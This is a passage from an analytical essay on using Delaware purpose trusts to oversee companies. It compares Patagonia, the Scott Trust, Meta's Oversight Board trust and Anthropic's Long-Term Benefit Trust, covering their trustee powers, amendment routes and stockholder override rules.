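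A stockholder supermajority clause can guard against trustees who are incompetent or who use their votes for a political cause unrelated to AI, since a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to stop them. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust, defends Anthropic's clause as a failsafe of this kind. But stockholders could also use the clause against good trustees. A narrower clause could let stockholders replace the trustees for proven misconduct and leave the trust in place.

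### Changing a trust without a court

Even if the agreement has no amendment clause, Delaware law supplies several ways to change it privately.

Section 3342 is the broadest of the provisions for modifying a trust. It allows an irrevocable trust to be modified with the written consent, or written non-objection, of its settlor, its trustees and other fiduciaries, and its beneficiaries. In a purpose trust without beneficiaries, the enforcers take the beneficiaries' place. Together these parties can change almost anything, including the purpose, and don't have to tell the public. The section applies while the settlor is "living", which for a corporate settlor apparently means as long as the company exists.

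Trustees have no duty to agree to a modification under section 3342, so the section is harmless as long as they are independent. But if the company is both settlor and enforcer, the trustees are the only other people who have to sign. A settlor can prevent such modifications only with a clause that expressly forbids modification under section 3342. Calling the trust irrevocable is not enough, because the section was written for irrevocable trusts.

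A *nonjudicial settlement agreement* under section 3338 is a private contract among everyone whose interest in the trust it would affect. They might use one to interpret an unclear term or appoint a trustee. The agreement generally cannot violate a material purpose of the trust unless the settlor signs it. Even then, section 3541 seems to prevent the parties from using it to replace the trust's purpose.

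Trustees can sometimes act alone by merging the trust into another one. Since July 2026 they can create an empty trust with the administrative rules they prefer, merge it into the original and run the original under the new rules. Morris Nichols presents this as a convenience, because the original trust keeps its bank accounts and tax number. It may also be a risk for an oversight trust, because trustees might try to use it to loosen the rules on their own meetings or terms. Trustees cannot use the merger power to materially change certain terms on who receives the property.

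*Decanting* moves the property into a new trust with different terms. Trustees can do this only if they have enough power to distribute the property. In July 2024, after a trial in a family dispute, Vice Chancellor Glasscock ruled that a decanting without that power was invalid and a "null act", according to a later opinion in the case. An agreement that forbids trustees to give away the special share should therefore also prevent decanting.

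### Patagonia's voting stock

The owners of Patagonia, the American outdoor clothing company, gave away the whole company and put a purpose trust in control of it. In September 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all of the voting stock, 2% of the company's shares, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which has no votes, went to the Holdfast Collective, a nonprofit that uses the dividends to fight climate change and protect land. Newspapers valued the company at about $3 billion.

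The trust exists to keep Patagonia committed to its values. It approves board members and changes to the company's founding documents, and no investor can buy enough shares to outvote it. A sale to a competitor would need the consent of trustees whose job is to protect the purpose. The family reportedly paid about $17.5 million in tax on the shares it gave to the trust, because a noncharitable trust lacks a charity's tax advantages.

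Patagonia's purpose trust protects the company from outsiders better than it checks the people already in charge. The company announced that the Chouinard family would guide the trust and choose its leaders, and family members stayed on the company's board. That makes sense for a founder who worries about future owners. An AI company's oversight trust has to restrain the current management, so it needs trustees from outside the company.

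Patagonia could also set up its trust more easily than most AI companies could. The family owned all the shares and the business funded itself, so no outside investors had to agree to the transfer. An AI company's investors may ask for an amendment clause in return for accepting a trust.

### Why the Scott Trust became a company

The Scott Trust protected the British newspaper *The Guardian* for more than 70 years before its trustees stopped using the trust form. C. P. Scott, the paper's longtime editor and owner, died in January 1932, and his son Edward drowned less than four months later. His other son, John, feared that taxes on another death would force the family to sell the paper. In 1936 John Scott gave his shares to a trust to preserve the paper's independence.

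The trustees had already replaced the original trust with a new one in 1948, because changes in the law seemed to have exposed it to tax. John Scott also gave up his exclusive right to choose the trustees, who from then on chose their own successors.

In October 2008 the trustees wound up the trust and moved its assets to a new company, The Scott Trust Limited, mainly because English law limits how long a noncharitable trust can last, while a company can continue indefinitely. Under its constitution, the company cannot pay dividends, and if it closes, any remaining assets must go to an organization with similar aims.

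Delaware's law would have removed the time limit that worried the trustees, so the case is a weak argument against purpose trusts there. It does show how much depends on the trustees. They could end a trust that had lasted for decades, and they used that power to protect the paper, but less committed trustees could have used it to harm the paper.

People can also disagree bitterly under a durable purpose. In December 2024 journalists went on strike over the planned sale of *The Observer*, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to Tortoise Media. Although the staff had a strong interest in the purpose, the decision belonged to the board, and the Scott Trust approved the sale.

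### Is a purpose trust only a promise?

The old objection to trusts without beneficiaries still matters. If nobody can make the trustees do their job, they have at most a moral obligation, and a company could call an advisory council a "trust" to make it sound more solid than it is.

Trust lawyers usually answer that appointing an enforcer solves the problem. David Hayton, an English trust scholar and later a judge, argued in 2001 that a trust needs someone who can hold the trustees to account, but that this person need not benefit from the property. On this view, an enforcer is the "somebody" Sir William Grant required in 1804.

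That answer addresses standing better than motive. The grandson will sue his great-aunt because he wants his school fees, but an enforcer gains nothing personally from winning and may have to spend months fighting well-funded opponents. Delaware reduces this problem by treating enforcers as fiduciaries by default, so they can get into legal trouble for neglecting the job. Courts can also award legal costs in trust disputes. Neither rule helps much if the enforcer is the company the trustees are supposed to oversee, since it has strong reason to tolerate passive trustees and sue active ones.

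Asking a court for a new enforcer is a partial remedy, but the trust agreement can rule this out. Morris Nichols welcomes exclusive standing because it lets settlors specify clearly who may sue. Such a clause can protect trustees from investors who want to obstruct them with lawsuits, but in a badly designed trust it would also leave employees and outside experts unable to do anything about trustees who never meet.

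A better reply to the objection is that once a company has transferred a special share to trustees, it no longer owns that share, whereas it could change its mind about a promise to consult them. If the company refuses to seat the directors the trustees elect, they can ask the Court of Chancery to decide who belongs on the board, even if nobody has the right to sue the trustees themselves.

A purpose trust with a weak enforcer is therefore still more useful than a promise if its trustees want to act, but it is of little use if they don't. For example, three trustees might hold a share that lets them elect a majority of the board, but leave those seats empty for two years. They would still hold the share, but the company would be without its overseers during that time, and only an enforcer with a reason to care would take the trustees to court.

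## The trust and company behind Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a group of outside experts who decide whether individual posts should stay up on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and advise Meta on its content rules. It is a useful model for AI oversight because Meta gave outsiders the final say over some of its decisions and set up a purpose trust to protect those outsiders. Most of that legal structure would work the same way if the board reviewed AI models instead of posts.

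### The trust, the company and their documents

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, created the trust on October 16, 2019. The original trust agreement, Facebook's *Oversight Board Trust* (2019), relies on section 3556, Delaware's law on purpose trusts, and makes the company the settlor. The trust started with $100, and the company announced $130 million in funding that December.

The trust has two kinds of trustee. The *corporate trustee*, at first Brown Brothers Harriman Trust Company of Delaware, holds the money and keeps the accounts. The *individual trustees* make most of the decisions, but not those about posts. The Oversight Board's *How We Are Governed* page listed six of them in 2025, including Kate O'Regan, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, and Robert Post, a former dean of Yale Law School.

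The trust owns Oversight Board LLC, which was formed a day later. The LLC signs a service contract with each board member and pays the members. It also employs the staff, partly through subsidiaries. The individual trustees automatically become managers of the LLC, so many of the same people run both entities.

Four documents govern the arrangement, and if two conflict, the higher-ranked one prevails. The bylaws set the ranking (Oversight Board, 2025). The trust agreement is first and the LLC agreement is second. The charter, which defines the board's authority, is third, and the bylaws, which set its procedures, are last.

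### One decision, step by step

Suppose a doctor posts a photograph of an injured protester on Instagram, and Meta removes it for showing violence. The doctor appeals to Meta, loses, and then has 15 days to ask the Oversight Board for a review. The bylaws do not guarantee one. A committee of board members chooses which cases to hear, normally within 90 days. In 2023 the board received about 400,000 appeals and decided about 50 cases.

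If the committee picks the doctor's case, the staff assign it to five members, at least one of them from the region that the post mainly affects. Their contracts with the LLC require them to take part and to keep the material confidential. Meta must send the history of the case and explain which rule it applied. It can withhold further information that it considers unnecessary, impractical to provide, legally privileged or unsafe to share. When the board reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump in 2021, the company declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions.

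The panel votes to restore the photograph and writes a draft decision, which all the board's members can read and comment on. A majority can send the case to a new panel. Otherwise, the staff publish the decision. The board aims to publish within 90 days of announcing that it has taken a case.

Meta then has seven days to put the photograph back, unless doing so could break the law. It also checks for identical posts in a similar context and restores them if it decides it has the technical and operational capacity. If the panel also recommended a new exception for medical images, Meta must respond publicly within 60 days, but it can refuse the recommendation.

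The people in this story have obligations under different documents, and some of those obligations are much easier to enforce than others.

| Who | Where their obligations come from | Who could enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| Board members | Their contracts with the LLC | The LLC |
| The LLC's managers | The LLC agreement | The trust, as owner |
| Trustees | The trust agreement | Meta, or an enforcer whom a court appoints |
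| Meta | The trust agreement and the bylaws | Probably the trustees, if anyone |

The trust agreement mentions the possibility of an enforcer but does not name one. Until a court appoints one, Meta, as settlor, has the clearest right to sue the trustees.

### Does Meta have to obey?

In the current trust agreement, which the Oversight Board (2025) also publishes, Meta and anyone else who gives the trust property "hereby commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the board's individual content decisions. This wording, which has not changed since 2019, is oddly weak. Promising to intend to follow decisions is a weaker commitment than promising to follow them, because people can honestly change their intentions.

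The bylaws use firmer wording, making each content decision "binding on Meta, unless implementation of a decision could violate the law". But the bylaws rank last among the four documents, so Meta's lawyers could argue that the weaker wording prevails. The trustees could reply that the two sentences do not conflict, since a company can both intend to follow a decision and have a duty to do so. They could add that the word "commit" would be pointless if Meta were free to ignore the board.

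The trustees are in the best position to bring such a case. Meta made its commitment in the agreement that governs their trust, their role includes protecting the board's independence, and they can spend the trust's money on lawyers. They would ask for a court order to restore the photograph, and a judge could easily supervise that order.

The doctor would have a much weaker claim, being neither a beneficiary of the trust nor a party to any of the four documents. Board members' contracts are with the LLC, not Meta, so they give the members no claim against Meta either.

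If the trustees sued over a single post, their case would therefore be arguable but uncertain. They would have no case if Meta refused a recommendation, because the bylaws expressly make recommendations non-binding. The trustees would also be suing the company that decides whether they keep their positions and whether the trust gets more money.

A 2023 case shows why the difference between the board's decisions and its recommendations matters. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook. Meta left the video up because it considered the speech newsworthy. The board overruled Meta, and Meta took the video down. The board also recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months, which would have affected him far more than the removal of one video, but Meta declined.

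### Why Meta used both a trust and an LLC

Because the trust owns the LLC, Meta cannot rewrite the LLC agreement or close the company whenever it disagrees with the board. The individual trustees can amend the agreement without Meta's consent, but they need its consent to merge or liquidate the LLC.

Without the LLC, the trustees themselves would have to employ the staff and sign the board members' contracts, and they would be the people to sue if something went wrong.

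An LLC can also give a management role to people who are not trustees. Under the LLC agreement of August 2023 (Oversight Board, 2023), the individual trustees managed the LLC together with the corporate trustee or its appointee. Under the 2025 documents, the board's three to five co-chairs have taken that place. They help set the budget and choose the executive director, who runs the staff. This gives the people who decide cases some control over the resources they need.

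The 2023 agreement also barred the individual managers from interfering in particular cases, and the 2025 bylaws keep a similar rule for trustees and managers. The rule protects the board from its administrators as well as from Meta. Without it, a manager worried about next year's funding might quietly advise the members to avoid an embarrassing case.

### Who chooses the board's members

Meta helped recruit the first members, together with the board's original co-chairs, but it has no formal role in choosing new ones. A committee of the board now looks for candidates, and the whole board votes on each one. Those who win a majority go to the individual managers, who have 30 days to appoint or reject them. Members serve three-year terms, for up to nine years in total. The managers automatically renew any member who wants to stay and has fulfilled the contract.

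The individual managers can remove a member early only for breaking the code of conduct, and the bylaws prohibit removal over a content decision. Removal also requires the consent of the individual trustees, but they are the same people as the individual managers, so their consent is not a separate check.

These rules are close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended for AI ethics boards. Members mostly choose their own successors, and Meta can't directly punish a member who votes against it. Meta's influence is indirect, since it appoints the trustees and the trustees confirm the members.

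### Meta's growing hold over the trustees

The trust agreement has changed at least six times since 2019, and the changes have given Meta more frequent opportunities to replace trustees.

| | October 2019 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individual trustees | 3 to 11 | 3 to 6 |
| Usual term | Five years | Two years at first, then three |
| When Meta can make a trustee resign without cause | For six months after each term | For the last six months of each term and, apparently, the first twelve months of the next |
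| Who must agree to amend the trust agreement | The individual trustees, Meta and the corporate trustee | The individual trustees and Meta |
| Purpose | To support an Oversight Board for Facebook and Instagram | To support independent decisions on content for one or more online platforms |

The published agreement gives the second period as "sixtwelve (612) months". Someone seems to have changed six months to twelve in December 2025 and left both numbers in the text.

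If twelve is right, a new trustee is safe from dismissal without cause for 18 months. For the next 18 months, Meta can make the trustee resign without giving a reason. This cycle then repeats. Under the 2019 terms, most trustees would have been safe for five years and then at risk for only six months. Trustees earn $200,000 a year, adjusted for inflation since 2019, so they also have a personal reason to want Meta's approval.

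Meta can dismiss a trustee at any time if someone has filed a formal complaint with law enforcement accusing the trustee of, for example, gross negligence or a serious crime. Meta does not have to wait for a charge or conviction. The other individual trustees can also remove a colleague by majority vote, with or without cause.

Only Meta can fill vacancies, and it may not appoint a serving board member. It must fill a vacancy when there are fewer than three individual trustees. If it fails to do so within 90 days, any remaining trustee can ask a court to appoint somebody. This prevents Meta from disabling the trust by leaving seats empty, although the rule requires only three trustees.

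Meta also names the chairperson, whose vote decides most ties. With six trustees, the chairperson and two other trustees can therefore decide most matters. The 2019 agreement had no chairperson.

Since June 2025, amendments have no longer needed the corporate trustee's consent, but this change probably matters less. Meta chose that trustee too, and a trust company has little reason to fight a large client over the independence of a content panel.

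The trustees still need Meta's consent to amend the trust agreement, adopt an investment plan, form a new company or move the trust out of Delaware. Since March 2020, a clause added by Facebook's *Deed of Amendment* (2020) has let Meta transfer its powers to somebody else or give them up permanently. Meta could, for instance, let a university choose the trustees. That would make the board more independent without changing its mandate, but a later management could take the power back unless Meta had given it up permanently.

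### How the board could end

Meta cannot revoke the trust or demand its money back. The trust has no end date, but the individual trustees can end it if they decide that its purpose "can no longer be fulfilled". Any remaining property then goes to organizations that protect free expression, which the trustees and Meta choose together. With Meta's consent, the trustees can also move all the property to another trust with the same or a similar purpose. Neither step requires a vote of the board's members.

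A hostile Meta would find it easier to stop paying. The bylaws commit Meta to funding the trust "upfront for at least six (6) years", but don't specify when the six years begin. If they began in 2019, they ended in 2025. Under the trust agreement, which takes precedence over the bylaws, nobody has to contribute more money, except that Meta must cover the managers' insurance premiums if the trust cannot. The trustees can recommend further funding, but Meta can refuse "in its sole and absolute discretion", under a clause that also dates from March 2020.

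Money Meta has already given is safer, because its grants to the trust are irrevocable. Meta added $150 million in July 2022. Suppose the trust held $90 million and the board spent $45 million a year. If Meta stopped funding the trust, the board could keep deciding cases for two years, including cases that embarrassed Meta. The trustees could cut costs and look for other American donors, since the agreement does not allow foreign ones. If they found none, they could eventually conclude that they could no longer fulfill the trust's purpose.

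Meta can therefore end the board without anyone's consent, but not quickly. An oversight body that holds several years of funding can survive a dispute with a chief executive, and perhaps outlast that executive's tenure.

Cutting back the board's authority while it still has money is harder. Meta can amend the part of the bylaws that contains its own commitments only with the individual managers' consent. If the amendment would remove any of the board's existing authority, two-thirds of the members must also agree. A change to the charter needs a majority of the members, a majority of the individual trustees and Meta's consent.

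### The January 2025 policy change

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. It also loosened its rules on hateful speech about subjects such as immigration and gender, and cut back automated enforcement against less serious violations. Meta did not ask the Oversight Board for an opinion first.

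Meta did not need anybody's consent to make one of the largest changes in its history of content moderation, and it did so without amending the charter, dismissing a trustee or refusing to carry out a decision. The board decides cases under Meta's content policies and values, so when Meta rewrites those policies, it also changes the rules that the board applies. Users could not appeal to the board over a fact-checker's rating, which the bylaws list only as a possible subject for future appeals.

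In April 2025 the board published its first decisions to take account of the new rules. It criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights. It ordered Meta to remove three posts from the 2024 riots in Britain, and agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos about transgender people. It also made 17 recommendations, but it could not order Meta to bring back the fact-checkers.

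In November 2025 the board accepted a request from Meta for advice on which countries to leave out when expanding the user-written notes internationally. Meta did not ask whether the notes were an adequate replacement for fact-checking, and the board's advice would not bind the company.

The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose an oversight body can block any model that fails the company's safety tests. A model fails, and the company lowers the passing score. The members keep their seats, their budget and their veto, but they can no longer block the model because it now passes. To prevent this, the charter would have to require the body's consent before the company could weaken the tests.

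### Is the board worth having?

Critics have said from the beginning that the board's mandate is too small. The board decides whether individual posts stay up, but it has no authority over the algorithms that choose what billions of people see. In 2020 a group of academics, journalists and civil rights campaigners founded a rival, the Real Facebook Oversight Board, to press the company on subjects outside the official board's reach. They argued that the official board made Facebook look accountable while leaving its business alone.

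Defenders reply that the board has changed Meta's rules as well as decisions on individual posts. In February 2024, after a case about an edited video of President Joe Biden, it called Meta's rule on manipulated media incoherent. Meta then changed its approach and began to label a much wider range of AI-generated content. The board also publishes its reasons, including dissents, which gives journalists and researchers information about Meta's rules that they would otherwise struggle to get.

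The critics are right about the mandate, and the events of January 2025 support them. Their charge that the board exists only for show is less convincing. If Meta had wanted only good publicity, it could have appointed a much cheaper advisory council and closed it when it became inconvenient, as Google did. Meta instead made an irrevocable gift of money to people who have repeatedly criticized it in public. A fairer complaint is that Meta made the board independent on questions that matter little to its profits.

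### Other companies and AI

The trust can now work for companies other than Meta. The Oversight Board's *Deed of Amendment* (August 2023) widened the trust's purpose to cover independent decisions, reviews and advice about content on "one or more online platforms". It also allowed the trust to support bodies set up under a law or regulation.

The trustees soon used the new wording. In 2024 the trust granted €15 million to set up the Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies to which users can take disputes with online platforms under European Union law. The Centre began with disputes about Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms do not have to follow its decisions.

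The documents also allow some work on AI. The board already reviews AI-generated posts on Meta's platforms. The trustees could probably argue that a chatbot's answers count as content on an online platform, although the bylaws would need to change before users could appeal over a private conversation with Meta's own chatbot. But "content governance" would not normally include a decision to train or release a model, so the trustees and Meta would have to widen the purpose again before the board could review such decisions.

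Other AI companies would also have good reason not to join. Meta appoints the trustees and can dismiss them, and they need its consent to form a new company. OpenAI or Google would be unlikely to let a competitor's appointees decide when it may release a model. An AI company that likes the structure would do better to copy it than to join.

An AI company that copied this structure would need to make some changes. A clause included for tax reasons lets Meta demand any of the trust's property in exchange for something of equal value. This does little harm while the trust holds mainly cash and investments. If the trust held a special share with the right to elect directors, the company could use the same clause to take back the share and give the trustees money instead.

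The rules on conflicts of interest would also have to be stricter. Meta can agree to excuse a trustee's conflict, which relieves the trustee of the usual legal consequences. Stephen Neal, the trust's chairperson in 2025, was also a director of Nvidia, which sells Meta many of the chips that run its AI. That connection is unlikely to affect a decision about a photograph on Instagram, but a director of an AI company's chip supplier would have an obvious conflict in a trust that could delay one of the company's models. Someone other than the AI company should decide whether to excuse that conflict.

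## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) hold one share of stock, which lets them elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. They affect Anthropic's conduct mainly through the directors they choose. The trust that Meta created has the same legal form, but it pays for a board that rules on individual posts.

### The design of 2023

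Anthropic created the trust in 2023, at the end of its Series C funding round. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust's aim as making directors accountable for balancing profit and public benefit when a decision's consequences would "reach far beyond Anthropic". Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who had earlier advised Facebook on its Oversight Board, helped the lawyers who drafted the trust.

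The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its main property is the company's Class T stock. Five voting trustees decide how to use the stock. A separate administrative trustee in Delaware has a few narrow tasks that keep the trust under that state's law.

The trust's purpose is similar to the company's. According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Like the directors of a public benefit corporation, the trustees therefore can't treat safety as their only concern.

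Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they lose no money if they delay a profitable model. Meta can dismiss its trustees during part of each term, whereas the only right Anthropic's lawyers describe for the company is the right to be consulted.

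Trustees serve one-year terms, so each needs the support of the others every year to stay on. Morley and colleagues present this as a form of accountability. It also lets a majority of the trustees remove a colleague who disagrees with them by waiting for that colleague's term to end.

The trustees' power over the board grew in steps. At first they could elect one of five directors. *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), based on the founding document obtained from the state of Delaware, reported that they would gain a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November. The third seat was due on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money early enough that the trustees could elect a majority two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

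The board now has seven seats, and the trust elects directors to four of them. Under Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, these directors make up a majority of the board's "authorized members". That wording protects the trust's majority if the other stockholders enlarge the board.

### Electing directors instead of reviewing decisions

The trustees cannot order Anthropic's managers to delay releasing a model that the trustees consider too dangerous. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the board and ask for information. Their only direct role in such decisions, described earlier, arises under Anthropic's safety policy when the company wants to go ahead because competitors already pose similar risks.

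If the directors approve the release anyway, the trustees can remove the four directors they elected and choose others. The only holder of a class of stock can normally do this by written consent, without a meeting. The four new directors could then outvote the other three and tell the chief executive to hold the model back.

Even then, the trustees can't instruct the new directors, who owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, so they have to find four qualified people who share their view of the model and are willing to join the board during a dispute. If the search takes three weeks, customers may already be using the model.

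The LTBT is therefore better suited to resolving long-running disagreements than to intervening in a single launch. If managers weakened their safety tests a little every year, the trustees could elect directors who would replace the chief executive. Meta's Oversight Board can get a photograph restored within a week, but it has no comparable power when Meta rewrites its content rules.

A vacancy weakens this power considerably. When one of the trust's board seats is empty, the trust's directors can only tie with the other three, and the chief executive breaks ties unless, as loops notes, he has a conflict of interest in the matter. The managers would therefore win an ordinary dispute with the trust's directors.

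Earlier versions of the certificate also required certain decisions, which Anthropic listed in an unpublished agreement, to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the one director whom investors elected. Even with every seat filled, the trust's majority of three out of five directors (60%) could not have made those decisions alone. According to loops, the certificate of September 2026 no longer has this rule.

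### What the trustees can find out

A separate agreement with the company lets the trustees request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to keep customers' information confidential or to avoid expense that clearly outweighs the benefit. This access is broader than what Meta gives its Oversight Board for a single case, but the trustees have to know what to ask for.

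The certificate also requires Anthropic to notify the trustees before it takes certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else, or selling or transferring stock that carries at least half of the votes. Stein-Perlman found that the notice period for the stock sale or transfer is five calendar days.

Five days is enough time to sign a consent that replaces directors if the trustees already have candidates, but very little time to understand a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars and then start looking for candidates. Stein-Perlman also thought the 50% trigger was too high and would have preferred 2%, but admitted having no idea how much that would burden the company.

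### Who can take the trustees to court

Under the trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust by suing the trustees, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake in the company for long enough. Morley and colleagues did not specify the required stake or holding period.

Stein-Perlman at first thought the company might use this clause to subvert the trust, but later reported advice that it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules. The advice is consistent with the statute, which does not let an enforcer use a lawsuit to rewrite the trust agreement.

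The choice of enforcers still favors commercial interests. Because the trust's purpose includes commercial success, investors could plausibly sue trustees who elected directors determined to close the business. But neither investors nor the company has a strong reason to sue trustees for doing too little.

If the company breaks the rules, the trustees can sue as the owners of the Class T share, so they don't need an enforcer.

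### The founders' share and the employees' stock

Until the public offering, holders of common stock elected two of the seven directors, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one. The registration statement instead gives the founders control of these three seats.

Their control comes from a single share of Class F stock, held by the Founder LLC. Popular AI lists the LLC's initial members as Anthropic's seven founders: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Christopher Olah, and Dario and Daniela Amodei. The share has no claim on profits, but it carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. That percentage stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

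A majority of the founders who remain in the LLC decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the Class A stock, which the public can buy. According to Lichtenberg, the share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. With seven members, four founders must agree to direct the share. If only three were left, two could control just over half of the general vote.

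The company's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters quoted the passage, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reprinted it. A reasonable argument for the arrangement is that the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and, without Class F, would lose their votes along with the shares. But the LLC gives votes without a financial stake to the managers whom the LTBT exists to check. Dario Amodei is the chief executive, and his sister Daniela is president and chair of the board.

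Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which also has no claim on profits and votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned vote as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, while Popular AI describes it as a vote on specified protections. An employee who leaves for a competitor loses the stock, according to documents attached to the filing (Rijo, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, 2026).

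Because the Founder LLC has more than half of the general vote, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have independent committees for pay and nominations, or a majority of independent directors. If the trustees fill their four seats with outsiders, Anthropic will have an independent majority anyway.

The founders' 50.1% would give them a majority if stockholders as a whole voted on removing one of the trust's directors for serious misconduct, but it does not let them choose those directors or remove them without cause.

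### How stockholders can change or end the trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers. All three applied to the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the trust and the company.

First, the trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. Second, the trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until November 2024, when the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. After that, the trustees would have been seeking consent from people they had appointed.

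Under the third route, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust or take away its powers, even if all five trustees object. Morley and colleagues wrote that the required majority would grow over time, but did not give the numbers. Stein-Perlman found two tests in the 2024 certificate, and stockholders needed to pass only one.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
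|---|---|---|
| **Test 1: a single vote** | | |
| All stock with general voting rights | 75% | 85% |
| **Test 2: three separate groups, all of which must agree** | | |
| The founders' voting common stock | A majority | 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | A majority | 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | A majority | 75% |

Neither test counted Class T votes or non-voting preferred stock. The Series A holders invested in 2021, when Anthropic raised $124 million from a group that included Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder and prominent funder of AI risk research. The second test required a separate vote of the Series A holders, which gave a veto to a group unusually interested in safety.

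Stockholders also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board to change the trust's rights in the certificate. With five directors, that meant four votes, so at least two of the trust's three directors had to agree. If the same rule applied to a full board of seven, stockholders would need six votes, including at least three from the trust's four directors.

The certificate seems to protect the trust even more strongly than this. Stein-Perlman read it, with some disbelief, to mean that the Class T stock lasts until the trustees agree to convert it, and that the company cannot take away the stock's powers in the meantime. According to loops, the September 2026 version similarly requires the trustees' consent, as well as supermajorities of several other classes, to convert Class T into ordinary stock. loops found no clause that allows the other stockholders to override the trust, and concluded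 that the override must be in the trust agreement.

If so, stockholders could get around the trustees' veto. If the trustees refused to convert their share, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust agreement to end the trustees' terms at once and have the company name their successors. The new trustees would then hold the share and could consent to the conversion. This would not violate the certificate, because the holder of the Class T share would have agreed.

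The Delaware procedures for privately modifying a trust, described earlier, are also available unless Anthropic's trust agreement excludes them. They normally require the trustees' consent.

### Who could reach those majorities

Before the offering, the second test depended mainly on the seven founders, who each own about 240 million shares. If they held equal amounts of voting stock, six of them had to agree to reach 75%, so any two could block the change. Under the older simple-majority rule, it took four to block it.

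Whether the founders could block the 85% test as well depended on how much of Anthropic's stock was non-voting, since non-voting stock doesn't count toward the test. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for charitable purposes. That implies roughly 17 billion shares in total, of which the founders' 1.7 billion are about 10%. If more than about a third of the stock had no votes, the founders held over 15% of the votes and could block the test. If the non-voting portion was smaller, outside investors could in theory have removed the trust's powers without any founder's vote, but they would have needed nearly every other vote, including those of employees.

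The offering's new structure has no separate class for the early investors, so the three-group test can't continue in its old form. The founders also now have 50.1% of the general vote, not counting their ordinary shares.

The table below applies the old percentages to the new votes. It assumes the founders also own 10% of the Class A stock. Their actual proportion is probably higher, because the Class N stock held by partners such as Amazon and Google has no votes.

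| Share of the general vote required | Class A votes needed in addition to Class F | Votes needed from other Class A holders, if the founders vote their own shares too |
|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | None | None |
| 75% | 50% | 44% |
| 85% | 70% | 67% |

The public's shares can never have more than 49.9% of the vote, so no supermajority is possible without the Founder LLC. The offering therefore protects the trust from outside investors, who might have combined against it in a dispute over profits. The founders are now the greater danger to the trust. Under an 85% rule, they would need two-thirds of the other Class A votes. That is a large share, but many investors would side with them in a public fight over a delayed product.

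Fewer founders also have to agree than before, since four can direct the Class F share, whereas six had to agree to pass the founders' part of the old three-group test.

The founders will lose fewer votes by giving shares away than one might expect. Rijo describes two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares owned by two charities.

### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

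*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the registration statement, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would be the most important change to the trust since 2023, because overruling it would no longer require outside investors' support.

The general vote alone does not support the claim. The founders' 50.1% would be enough only if a simple majority could override the trust, and in that case the founders would not need the employees' votes. Employees who own Class A stock could add some votes, but they would need a very large holding to bring the total to 75% or 85%.

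The claim makes sense if the override has its own rule requiring separate approval by the Class F and Class E holders. That would fit the descriptions of Class E as a tie-breaker and a vote on specified protections, and it would fill the gap left in the old three-group test when preferred stock disappears. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, but the cover page of the registration statement does not list the matters on which Class E votes or the majority it needs. Requiring 85% of Class E would protect the trust much better than requiring half.

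If Mowshowitz is right, the arrangement lets Anthropic founders and employees who object to the trust's directors use a formal vote instead of threatening to leave, as OpenAI employees did in November 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

Employees might be a better check than investors. Many joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some would understand the technical dispute. But they would be voting on whether to keep a body that had just made their own shares less valuable, and they would be voting alongside founders who manage their careers.

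### Is the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman made the case against the LTBT in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Anthropic and its lawyers had both disclosed that stockholders could override the trustees, but not how many stockholders it would take. Without knowing that number and who owned the voting shares, outsiders could not tell whether the trust restrained the company, since it would have little power if a few friendly investors could abolish it.

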